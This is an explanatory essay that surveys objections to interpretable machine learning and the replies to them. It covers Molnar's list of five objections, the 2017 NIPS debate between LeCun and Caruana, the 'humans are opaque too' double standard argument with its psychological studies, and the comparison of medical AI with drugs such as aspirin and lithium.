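# Common arguments against interpretable machine learning, and the replies to them

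## The five objections and the terms of the dispute

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to make models' predictions understandable to people. Some researchers build models simple enough to read. Others use a second method to explain a complicated model without changing it. Interest in both approaches grew quickly in the 2010s, as neural networks overtook older methods at recognising images and speech. Critics have argued throughout that the aim is unattainable, that it requires giving up too much, or that explanations mislead the people who rely on them.

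The literature often cites a medical case from the mid-1990s, when a research project trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model was a set of readable rules, including one, reported in Kim and Doshi-Velez's tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), that patients with asthma have a lower risk from pneumonia. Doctors believe the opposite and treat such patients aggressively. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, published in the magazine Nautilus, explained that this treatment had produced the rule. The hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, which worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. The pattern in the records was real, but acting on it would have been dangerous.

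The project had also trained neural networks on the same records, but nobody could interpret them. Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher who had worked on the project, later wrote with colleagues that if the rules had learned the asthma pattern, the networks certainly had too. Without the rules, testing a network on more records from the same hospital would not have exposed the fault. The network would have scored well because the asthma patients in those records had also received the extra care. A hospital that then used the network to decide whom to send home would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had made them appear low-risk.

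### Models, weights and black boxes

A trained model is a procedure that turns facts about a case, called features, into a prediction. For a loan, the features might include the applicant's income and the number of payments she has missed. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the procedure until its predictions fit a large set of past cases.

The simplest common type is the linear model. It multiplies each feature by a number, the feature's weight, and adds up the results:

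score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a fixed starting value. For example, a lender's model might start everyone at 20 points, add 3 for each thousand of monthly income, and subtract 12 for each missed payment. The lender approves anyone with at least 15 points. An applicant who earns four thousand a month and has missed two payments scores 20 + 12 − 24 = 8, so the lender turns her down. She can see why, and she can work out that with one fewer missed payment she would have scored 20 and got the loan.

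A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions (has the applicant missed a payment? does she earn more than three thousand?) and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. A generalized additive model, or GAM, keeps the addition of the linear model but puts a curve in place of each weight:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The effect of age on a patient's risk can then stay flat until sixty and rise steeply afterwards, and a doctor can check on the plot whether this makes sense. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, gives the usual reason for calling linear models and decision trees interpretable, which is that a person can go through the computation step by step.

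Neural networks also start from weighted sums, but they stack them in layers and apply a nonlinear function to each sum before passing it on, so no single weight has a meaning a person could state. *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, an interview in IEEE Spectrum, has a section headed "A Black Box With 500 Million Knobs", where the knobs are the weights. LeCun explains in the interview that engineers accept so many weights because a linear model cannot recognise objects from the raw pixels of an image. Someone first has to design useful features by hand, which is slow and difficult.

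A black box is a model whose predictions a person cannot follow from its workings. Complexity can cause this, and so can secrecy. Critics of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, object that its owner does not disclose how it works. A secret linear model would be just as opaque to the defendant. Research on neural networks does not address opacity caused by secrecy, but disclosure would.

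A developer can deal with the complexity in two ways. She can choose an interpretable model, such as a small tree or a GAM, so that the model itself explains each prediction. Or she can train a black box and obtain a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. LIME, a well-known method, takes a single case, makes many slightly altered copies, records what the black box predicts for each, and fits a small linear model to those predictions. The linear model's weights serve as the explanation of the black box's prediction for the original case.

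An explanation of this second kind can be wrong. LIME might attribute an applicant's rejection to her missed payments when the network had relied mostly on her postcode. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes how the model reached its output. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) puts faithfulness at the core of the debate, because a false but convincing explanation gives people unfounded confidence.

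### Molnar's list

In 2018 Christoph Molnar, a statistician who writes on interpretable machine learning, posted a thread that collected the common arguments against the field and answered them. He found five. In outline, these are the objections, with the kind of reply that defenders of interpretability make:

1. *Humans cannot explain themselves either.* People accept decisions from doctors and judges whose thinking nobody can inspect, so to ask more of a machine is a double standard; Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took this line in a 2018 interview. Defenders reply that the comparison skips the legal and ethical reasons for wanting an explanation in the first place.
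2. *Performance matters more.* If a model predicts well under careful testing, understanding it adds nothing that a patient or a borrower would notice. The reply is the asthma rule: test data can share the faults of the training data.
3. *Interpretability slows adoption.* Every month spent making a useful system explicable is a month in which nobody benefits from it. Defenders answer that people are slow to take up systems they have no way of checking.
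4. *Linear models are not interpretable either.* Nobody can hold ten thousand weights in mind, so the supposedly readable alternative is no more readable than the network. This, the reply runs, is a point about size, and small models escape it.
5. *Explanations give an illusion of understanding.* People come away from an explanation feeling that they understand the model when they do not. Defenders say that researchers can test for this, by comparing explanations with the model and by finding out what readers can do with them.

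Molnar also proposed that developers first build the best-performing model, whatever its type, and then interpret it with tools that work on any model. This concedes a good deal to people who put performance first, because they give up no accuracy and only have to do some further work once the model exists.

The thread ties some of the objections to Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Ian Goodfellow, well-known names in deep learning, the branch of the field that works with many-layered neural networks. Molnar's report is the source for their remarks. The blog post *Deep Learning and the Demand for Interpretability* describes a popular view in machine learning circles that the demand for complete interpretability is "overblown" because humans also explain their decisions poorly, but it names no source for this view. Remarks from those years may not reflect what the speakers think now. Bengio is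 a co-author of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which warns that the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer can mislead and is not enough for trustworthy interpretability. This suggests that he and his co-authors consider explanation important.

### The debate at NIPS

Researchers had already taken up the dispute over performance in public at a symposium on interpretability, held on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference. Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues collected its papers as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). The organisers generally favoured interpretability. Their announcement, NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggested that officials might examine what a crime-prediction model had learned to find out what drives crime and design better policy.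 It made a stronger claim about self-driving cars, that plain black boxes "will not suffice" because engineers need ways to understand rare but serious mistakes.

The symposium included a moderated debate on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, both symposium organisers, argued that it is, while Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University and Yann LeCun argued that it is not. The conference's entry, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), omits Weinberger.

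LeCun based his case on testing. He pointed out that doctors use drugs without waiting for an explanation of how they work. Researchers try a drug on animals and then on people, in stages, and stop the trial if it does too much harm. Doctors gave patients aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana used the pneumonia records to reply that people can find some faults in a test only if they can read the model. LeCun granted that testers have to be careful.

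Much of the difference between them is in how hard it is to run another test. A program that plays Go can easily produce new games, and enough of them will probably expose any weakness it has. A hospital cannot produce new pneumonia patients, and it would have to withhold intensive care from asthmatics to find out by experiment what happens to them without it. LeCun's drug trials are somewhere between these. They give the treatment to some patients and withhold it from others, whereas scoring a model on old records involves no such intervention. His analogy therefore supports trials of models in use more than it supports the testing most models get.

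*My NIPS write up*, by a data scientist who attended, describes the excitement in the room and connects the debate with an old division between people who want to understand how learning works and people who want results, even without understanding. At the same conference, Ali Rahimi had compared current machine learning to alchemy in a prize lecture. LeCun objected to that as well. He wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that understanding is good, but that in the history of technology the working device has almost always come before the theory of it. Rahimi's complaint concerned the theory of why training methods work, which is a separate matter from whether anyone can follow a given model's prediction, so a person could agree with LeCun on the first and with Caruana on the second.

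### Four camps

The positions that people have taken since then fall into roughly four camps, and some researchers have a foot in more than one.

The first objection is that testing a model's performance is enough. LeCun argued for this view at NIPS. The physicist Matthew Schwartz goes further and holds that interpretability of AI is neither achievable nor necessary, according to Golubeva's reply to him, *On interpretability in AI* (2022). Golubeva, who went into AI research because of the interpretability problem, disagrees with him entirely.

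A second camp wants interpretable models from the start, at least where mistakes are serious. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, makes this demand in the title of her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Caruana is also in this camp, though he concedes more to the other side than the title of his talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, might suggest. He accepts that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to understand, and regards this as a limit on what hospitals can safely use.

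Molnar's proposal falls in the third camp, which explains black-box models after they are trained. Its members think people can have the best available predictions and also an explanation of them. Madsen and colleagues describe this camp and the previous one as two paradigms, each with its own way of trying to guarantee faithful explanations, and suggest that the field look for new paradigms.

The fourth camp objects that the meaning of "interpretability" is unclear. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that writers used the word for several different things. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined it as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and criticized how researchers measured it. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in practice and inferred that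 it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable and looked for the most accurate model of that type. Neither method tests whether people understand the model.

The vagueness matters because most of the objections apply to one kind of interpretability but not another. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, propose three standards that help sort the objections: how well the model predicts, how accurately the interpretation describes what the model has learned, and how relevant the interpretation is to a particular human audience. The claim that performance matters more concerns the first standard. It applies mainly to people who would replace a black box with a simpler model that predicts worse, and has little force against Molnar, who keeps the black box. The complaint about linear models likewise applies to those who offer such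 models as the readable alternative, but not to someone who wants a post hoc explanation of a network. Anyone who takes Molnar's approach, however, has to meet the second standard separately, because the explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. The illusion of understanding is a problem for both approaches, because readers can misjudge how well they understand an explanation as easily when it is accurate as when it is false.

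Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reports that he and his colleagues still meet reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal", including the claim that good models are bound to be uninterpretable. He replies that neural networks are closed systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without giving up on understanding them. Skeptics who compare models with human decision-makers argue instead that people understand one another poorly, so machines should not have to be easier to understand.

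## The objection that humans cannot explain themselves either

Geoffrey Hinton made this objection in a 2018 interview with WIRED. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (Wilk, 2019) quotes him as saying "People have no idea how they do that" and "Neural nets have a similar problem". Hinton wanted officials to regulate AI by how well it performs rather than by whether it can explain itself.

A woman who spots her brother in a crowd is almost always right, but she could not write down how she recognised him, and nobody trusts her eyes less for that. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions that people are notoriously bad at explaining how they recognise faces or what attracts them to a particular person. Hiring and sentencing may be more like recognising a face than like adding up points. If so, employers and judges can explain their decisions no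 better than an engineer can explain a neural network's.

### The double standard argument

The philosophical version of the objection comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because the critics overestimate how transparent people can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their case in three steps:

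1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers are.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.
3. The demand is therefore a mistake.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic must reject at least one of them. The support for premise 1 is psychological. People explain their decisions afterwards, but their reasons often do not match the process behind the decision, and much of that process consists of hunches nobody can inspect. The support for premise 2 is that society already lets people make serious decisions despite this. If their limited transparency is good enough for a court or a hospital, the same amount should be good enough in a machine.

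Zerilli and colleagues think that people justify actions by citing beliefs and goals, and that explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, illustrates the idea with a hiring committee that might tell a candidate her references were unconvincing. It would never describe what happened in its members' brains, and she would not want it to. By analogy, a rejected borrower should be told that she had missed too many payments, but she has no claim to an account of what Zerilli and colleagues call the "architectural innards" of the program.

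Their argument therefore opposes people who insist on following the whole computation, but it has little force against Molnar's proposal to keep the black box and explain its predictions afterwards. An explanation of that kind may be all that Zerilli and colleagues ask for. Vaassen points out a difficulty in their proposal, though. Many philosophers deny that current algorithms have beliefs or goals, and if they are right, an explanation that cites beliefs and goals would describe the committee but not the program.

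The case of Eric Loomis shows the double standard in practice. In 2013 he pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without the owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, based partly on an algorithm that rated him as likely to reoffend. He appealed on the ground that the algorithm was proprietary, so he could not find out how it had reached this rating. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, contrast his complaint with the treatment of human judges. Few people seem troubled that judges evaluate defendants every day without explaining how they arrive at their judgments.

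The comparison with judges does not answer Loomis's complaint about secrecy, because no judge could publish how her brain works. The double standard argument is therefore a stronger defense of a neural network that nobody can follow than of a simple formula that a company refuses to disclose.

### How well people know their own reasons

Some of the evidence for premise 1 comes from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* cites experiments in which people "simply make up explanations" and concludes that people are black boxes too. The experiments show that a person can explain her own behaviour fluently without knowing what caused it, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in people with intact brains.

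Studies of "choice blindness" come closer to ordinary life. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes one by Johansson and colleagues. The experimenters showed each participant photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph she had not chosen, and asked her to justify her choice. Most participants did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for preferring the face they had just turned down. Those reasons cannot have caused the original choice, because the participants had chosen the other face.

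Buckner, one of the philosophers Peters criticises, concludes from such results that people have no direct access to the causes of their decisions and have to infer them. He thinks a fair assessment would rate people and neural networks as similarly transparent.

Nisbett and Wilson's earlier article, *Telling more than we can know* (1977), examined people's verbal reports on their own mental processes. Bonezzi and colleagues cite it for the point that introspection can contain biases the person is unaware of. This extends the problem beyond trick photographs. A recruiter could honestly report that she had looked only at experience when an applicant's accent had also influenced her.

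These findings apply to some decisions more than others. People seldom have criteria for the attractiveness of a stranger's face, which helps explain why they invent some when an experimenter asks. But a loan officer who applies a written rule against lending to anyone with two missed payments can state the rule before she sees the application. A colleague can apply it and get the same answer, and her explanation will usually be correct. Many decisions about loans, benefits and admissions are based at least partly on such rules.

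Zerilli and colleagues emphasise decisions in which intuition and personal impressions play a large part. But Peters notices that they move from the claim that people are often mistaken about their motives to the stronger conclusion that human decisions are no more transparent than algorithmic ones. The evidence supports the first claim, but it does not rule out that people are more transparent than a black box in some kinds of decision, which is all a critic needs to show.

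*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) raises a different problem for premise 1, which is that "transparent" does not describe a single scale. A linear model is interpretable in that it is simple, but its simplicity does not explain what in the world its predictions depend on. Lipton thinks people are nearly the reverse. Nobody can break a human decision down into weights, but a person can explain what she did by drawing on a broad knowledge of society and the physical world. Anyone who claims that AI is "at least as transparent" as people therefore has to specify which kind of transparency they mean.

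### Why people think they understand judges

Bonezzi and colleagues asked why the opacity of human decisions bothers people so little. They hypothesized that people believe they understand human decision-makers better than they understand algorithms, and that this belief is partly an illusion. They borrowed a method from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they are asked to explain it.

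In the first experiment 400 people, recruited online, read about parole decisions. Half read that a judge evaluates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and half read that an algorithm does. Within each half, some participants first rated how well they understood the evaluation, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something, and only then gave a rating. The researchers repeated the experiment with recruiters who screen video interviews and with radiologists who read scans. These were the average ratings, from about a hundred people in each cell:

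| Decision-maker | Person, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who rated their understanding immediately claimed to understand the judge better than the algorithm by 1.39 points. Among those who had first tried to explain the process, the gap was 0.19. Trying to explain lowered both ratings, but the algorithm's fell by less than half as much as the judge's. The recruiter is a partial exception. A gap of 0.80 remained after people had tried to explain how recruiters work, so some of the advantage people claim in understanding other people may be real.

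Two further experiments tested where the illusion comes from. Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that a judge, but not an algorithm, makes it the same way. They told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to evaluate a defendant's risk, and told others that it is very difficult. This time participants rated their understanding before and after explaining. Among those told that the task was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told that it was difficult, ratings for the judge fell by only 0.48. The fall for the algorithm did not differ significantly between the two groups.

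In the other experiment, some participants described how they differed from a radiologist, or from an algorithm, before rating their understanding. The drop for the radiologist shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36. Both results fit the hypothesis that people project their own thinking onto other people, though the researchers say projection is probably not the only cause.

The participants in these studies were onlookers with no information about how the judge or the algorithm worked. No judge took part, so the results cannot show whether judges know their own reasons, which is what premise 1 concerns. They show why the public might tolerate opaque judges while objecting to opaque software. Bonezzi and colleagues also ask whether the standard for algorithms is unwarranted, given that algorithms often predict better than people do. But even if people want explanations from software because they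 wrongly believe they understand judges, the demand may be justified for some other reason.

The ratings may also understate what people know about judges. A participant who hears that a judge refused parole because of two earlier offences understands something useful, even though she could not describe how a judge weighs offences against age and good behaviour. When an experimenter asks her to describe the process in detail, she may start to take "understand" to mean knowing those details, and lower her rating. If so, some of the drop reflects a change in how she interprets the question.

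### Causes and justifications

Suppose a judge refuses a prisoner parole and says it is because he reoffended the last time he was released. Her statement can be a causal account of her decision, which is true only if the earlier offence influenced it. It can also be a justification, which offers the offence as a good reason to keep him in prison. The prisoner can contest the justification without knowing anything about her mind, by showing that the record confuses him with someone else or that the law does not allow her to count that offence.

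The psychological experiments undermine the causal account. They give grounds to doubt that the offence moved the judge, who may have disliked the prisoner's manner and found the offence in the file afterwards. They weaken the justification much less. If the offence is real and the law makes it relevant, an appeal court can uphold the decision whatever her actual motive was. A true causal account may also justify nothing. If a judge admitted that she had refused parole because she was hungry, her explanation would be transparent, but it would give the prisoner strong grounds for appeal.

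In reply to the objection, Lipton doubts that anyone who claims that people cannot explain their actions lives by that claim and never asks another person for an explanation. He adds that the speakers at his conference could all explain why they had submitted papers and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. The conference example works because it involves deliberate planning, which people can often report. But asking for explanations does not prove that the answers correctly identify what caused the actions, and Lipton grants that people may lie or explain only part of what they did. People also ask to find out whether the other person has a good reason and will stand by it.

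Even when a decision can be justified, we still need to know what caused it. A prejudiced judge can find a respectable reason in almost any file, so a court that examines only her stated reasons will miss her prejudice. To detect it, the court would have to compare her decisions across many similar prisoners. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) describes using explanations in disputes to establish whether a decision-maker used certain criteria properly. This requires finding out whether a criterion affected the decision and judging whether it should have.

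The objection tends to leave out that causal explanations are easier to test on a machine than on a person. Vaassen adopts a standard philosophical account on which one thing causally explains another if changing the first, and leaving the other causes alone, changes the second or its probability. An engineer can test this directly by changing the number of missed payments in an application from two to one, leaving the rest as it was, and running the program again. She can repeat this thousands of times without the earlier runs affecting the later ones. The same test is hard to run on a judge, because she would probably notice if the same prisoner came before her twice with one fact changed.

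The test needs access to the program and can mislead when features interact. Even so, it suggests that premise 1 is true of some black boxes in a way that weakens the conclusion. If investigators can get better causal accounts from a machine than from a person, they have a reason to ask for them.

Justification is harder to get from a machine. A post hoc method such as LIME might show that missed payments lowered an applicant's score by a certain amount. That is at best a causal claim, and the lender still has to judge whether missed payments should be treated that way. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, criticise attempts to equate explaining a black box with making its decisions interpretable afterwards, because this risks misleading the public about the normative features of the model. The lender can supply the missing justification only if its staff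 understand the model well enough to defend what it does.

Institutions also supply much of the justification for human decisions. Maclure, another critic whom Peters discusses, argues that judicial norms and social checks may make up for the limits of individual minds. A trial judge who deceives herself still has to give reasons that lawyers can attack. On this view, the objection is wrong to compare a single human mind with a single program, because that ignores the court around the judge. But a government could build similar procedures around software. Maclure's argument is a reason to require them, but it doesn't settle how much of the program's workings they would need to expose.

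### Whether giving reasons changes later decisions

Peters thinks that even Maclure concedes too much, because he seems to accept that an individual person is as opaque as an AI system. In Peters's view, a person who gives a reason both describes her past thinking and commits herself to acting on that reason in future. Other people will criticise her if she does not. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will find it awkward to hire someone with even less experience the next day. Her explanation may have been wrong when she gave it, but it becomes more accurate as she adjusts her behaviour to match.

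He finds support in the same research that his opponents cite. When Johansson's group later asked participants to choose between the same faces again, those who had missed the swap chose the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement, then falsely told some of them that they had endorsed the opposite claim. Many did not notice and defended an opinion they had never held. The change in attitude was still present a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for the new opinion.

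A post hoc explanation of a black box does not change how the black box makes its predictions. Peters imagines a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a separate explanation method that reports age as the cause because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. That explanation will remain false until a programmer corrects it, whereas a human official who had cited age could start to rely on age.

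The reply has less force for the person who received the original decision. If a recruiter rejects an applicant because of her accent but cites her lack of experience, the recruiter's later consistency may help other applicants, but the first one has still received a false explanation. The follow-up studies also measured whether people stuck to a choice or an opinion, not whether the reasons they gave, such as a face's friendly smile, later guided their choices between other faces. Peters needs the claim about reasons, which he supports mainly by arguing that if people often failed to act on the reasons they give, others would constantly accuse them of inconsistency, and such accusations are rare.

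Accusations could also be rare because an applicant sees only the decision about her and cannot compare it with the recruiter's other decisions. Even the recruiter's colleagues may not notice a pattern when the stated reason is as vague as "not the right fit". The argument is more convincing in medicine and the courts, where Peters expects it to apply most strongly because colleagues check one another's work.

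Peters also distinguishes kinds of opacity by where they come from. An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis but no longer able to say why. She may have learned the reasons in medical school and applied them deliberately for years until they became habit. Her intuition is now opaque, but it came from reasons that were open to criticism, whereas a neural network's correlations did not. Peters admits that people absorb stereotypes in the same way they absorb good medical practice, so a doctor's training does not guarantee that her intuitions are sound.

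He concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of a black box, and he knows of no study that has directly compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. His conclusion is enough to reject the claim that people are never more transparent, but not to determine which of the two a hospital should trust.

### What the person judged needs to know

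Vaassen argues, without comparing people with machines, that opaque decisions undermine the autonomy of those whose lives depend on them. He uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to shape one's life through one's own deliberate choices. A student who wants a particular job, for example, can plan for it only if she knows what will count. If she learns that she was rejected last year because of poor references, she can find better ones. Without an explanation, she cannot tell whether to change her references, take another course or give up.

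A job applicant who wants a program's decision explained needs to know which changes to her application would change the result, but she does not need the program's code. She could ask before the decision which factors will matter. An explanation can also fail by containing too little, as when an employer tells her that she was rejected because she applied.

Vaassen's argument still applies after improvements that would satisfy many other critics. Even if engineers made a hiring program accurate and unbiased, and the company let rejected applicants have their cases checked by a second method, the student would still not know what to do differently. According to Vaassen, writers on explainable AI have mostly overlooked this. He cites a survey of more than a hundred texts that lists twenty-eight goals for explanation but doesn't mention helping affected people influence the result.

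Vaassen's demand also applies to a committee that does not disclose its criteria, so his argument does not depend on a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues could accept much of what he asks for, because "your references were weak" is the kind of explanation they recommend. They disagree with him mainly about whether the opacity of human decisions is a reason to stop asking, and less about what an applicant should be told.

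The experiments on self-explanation create a problem for human decision-makers, because a committee may sincerely blame the references when something else caused the rejection. The student would then spend a year improving the wrong thing, as she would if a machine gave her a false explanation. Vaassen demands a true causal account, and people's failure to give one does not excuse machines. If people are bad at giving such accounts, the natural response is to ask committees to fix their criteria in advance and record how they applied them.

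### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

A defender of interpretability can also accept the double standard and argue that it is fair. People may tolerate opacity in judges because they have no alternative. Nobody knows how to make a brain readable, and inspecting judges' thoughts would violate their privacy. A program has no privacy to violate, although its owner may have trade secrets. Developers also choose how to build it. When a readable model would work, "people are opaque too" is a weak reason to choose an unreadable one. Much of the practical dispute depends on a separate question, whether the readable model would predict as well.

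Machines also break down in ways that an explanation in terms of reasons cannot diagnose. If a self-driving car brakes on an empty road because of a faulty sensor, telling engineers that it braked to avoid an obstacle does not help them. They need to know which component failed, so they must examine the "architectural innards" that Zerilli and colleagues would leave out. This is a reason to give engineers and accident investigators that information, but it does not follow that every passenger or borrower needs it.

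Hill rejects premise 2 on broader grounds. He is willing to grant that AI is as transparent as people are, but he argues that the hidden part differs. Human decision processes evolved slowly, in similar environments, and are much alike from one person to another. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. People can therefore accept not seeing how one another decide, because they have a fair idea of what the hidden processes will and will not produce, but they have no comparable experience of AI.

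Hill's main example is extreme. Some writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, fear that a powerful AI system could carry out an instruction in a way that destroys humanity, for instance by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do that, however mysterious her intuitions. Hill argues that showing that AI can give reasons as well as people can does not answer this fear, because a plausible reason might hide the danger. He does not claim that the fear is justified.

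Hill's more familiar example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues answer worries about biased software by pointing out that people are biased too. Hill thinks this is a powerful reply to the charge that software repeats human prejudice. But it does not answer the fear that software will produce new forms of prejudice, hidden in new ways, that people who know only the old forms would not think to look for.

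Hill denies that he applies a double standard. He judges any decision-maker by how stable, uniform and safe its hidden processes are. He would not trust a new kind of human with decisions either, if their minds varied as much as AI systems do and they might be as indifferent to other people.

He gives little evidence that human processes have these qualities, and for some decisions they may not. Two judges can reach very different decisions about the same prisoner. Uniformity can also make matters worse, since a program used by many courts will repeat the same mistake in all of them, while one judge's quirks affect only her own court. Vaassen reports that Cathy O'Neil includes this kind of scale among the features she uses to identify the most harmful algorithms. It is a reason to scrutinize widely used software more closely, whether or not Hill is right about human nature.

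The part of Hill's argument about unfamiliar mistakes is stronger, and it does not depend on the paper clip example. The asthma rule from the pneumonia project was a mistake of this kind, since no doctor would have made it. A hospital that followed the advice of Zerilli and colleagues might ask only for the kind of reasons a doctor gives. For a patient with asthma, a post hoc method could list her youth and normal blood pressure, both sensible reasons to send her home. If the network had also lowered its estimate of her risk because of her asthma, a doctor reading that explanation would have no reason to object.

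## The objection that performance matters more than understanding

A hospital that doesn't trust explanations could ignore them and judge a model only by how often it is right. On this view, if a network predicts well for thousands of patients who weren't in its training data, the hospital already knows what matters to the next patient. Hinton wanted officials to regulate AI on this basis. Philosophers of medicine have developed the idea in more detail, because doctors have always had to decide whether to use treatments that nobody can explain.

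### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London made a well-known version of the argument in 2019. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) rejects his conclusion but repeats two of his examples, aspirin and lithium. LeCun had also used the aspirin example at NIPS. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people think doctors should have withheld either drug until someone could explain how it worked. London concludes that a model that has performed well in careful trials should not be withheld for lack of an explanation either.

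London argues that medicine in particular should rank evidence above explanation, because medical theory is patchy and doctors often have better evidence that a treatment works than they have for any theory of why. An engineer who designs a bridge, by contrast, understands the materials and loads so well that her explanation is itself a good reason to trust the bridge. Surgeons long preferred the harmful practice of radical mastectomy because it seemed plausible that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

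London also doubts that a readable model would supply the missing knowledge. A model trained on records learns which facts tend to occur together, and a doctor who can read it may mistake these associations for causes. Suppose a model predicts lower risk for patients who take a certain vitamin, but only because those patients were healthier to begin with. The doctor might start prescribing the vitamin in the belief that it lowers risk.

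London argues that developers should name the exact task a model is for, test it on data from varied settings, run trials that compare it with usual care, and keep checking it once hospitals start to use it, rather than rely on a single test score. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) criticises London's argument but commends him for insisting that these trials measure patient outcomes as well as predictive accuracy. American regulators already take a similar view. Grote notes that the Food and Drug Administration classes such models as medical devices, in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray machines.

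Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that unexplained practice in medicine goes well beyond drugs. Doctors call some illnesses idiopathic, meaning that they do not know the cause, and diagnose others by ruling out every alternative. Blackman and Veerapen cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines are based only on expert opinion.

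Hospitals already use some black boxes. In *Building a house without foundations*, an interview study on AI in intensive care that covered 24 countries, one participant describes the monitors that anaesthetists use. The monitors' algorithms are patented, so the anaesthetist just gets a number. But a skilled anaesthetist can also look at the raw recording of the patient's brain activity and form her own opinion. A doctor with a risk prediction may not have a second source of information like this about the patient.

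Another version of the argument is that opacity is a problem only when it gets in the way of some purpose. Grote holds this view and counts the philosopher Krishnan (2020) among those who share it. Krishnan argues that people can achieve the aims behind the demand for interpretability by other means. A lender who worries about discrimination, for example, can compare approval rates across groups of applicants without looking inside the model. Anyone who still insists on interpretability then has to name an aim that such checks would not achieve.

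### When a good score would be enough

Molnar replied to the objection by listing the conditions under which performance would be enough:

- The loss function captures the whole problem. A loss function is the formula that training tries to minimise, and it puts a number on how bad each wrong prediction is.
- The data come from a controlled setting, so that the patterns in them will still hold when people act on the predictions.
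- Nobody needs to learn anything about the problem itself.

A program that plays Go meets all of these conditions. The rules define exactly what winning is, the program can generate its own games, and its owner may not care why a move is good. Medical applications rarely meet any of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim explain the difference in general terms by tracing the need for interpretability to incompletely specified problems. In these problems, the scoring formula omits some of what people want, so a better score need not mean a better result.

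If the loss function for a model that advises a hospital whom to admit simply counts wrong predictions, a patient who dies at home counts the same as a patient who spends an unnecessary night on the ward. The developers can fix this by weighting the death a hundred times more heavily, but they would find it much harder to put a number on whether a patient can question the decision to send her home.

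In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), an essay first published in 2019, Sparrow and Hatherley acknowledge the force of London's comparison with drugs. But they reply that medicine involves relations between people as well as cures, and that an opaque system deprives patients of answers to important questions about their treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses the decision to stop treatment that will not help, where such answers matter a great deal. Disputes over these decisions often arise because doctors have not been open about what they expect or why they want to stop. Even here, though, the paper suggests that better predictions might make up for the loss of transparency.

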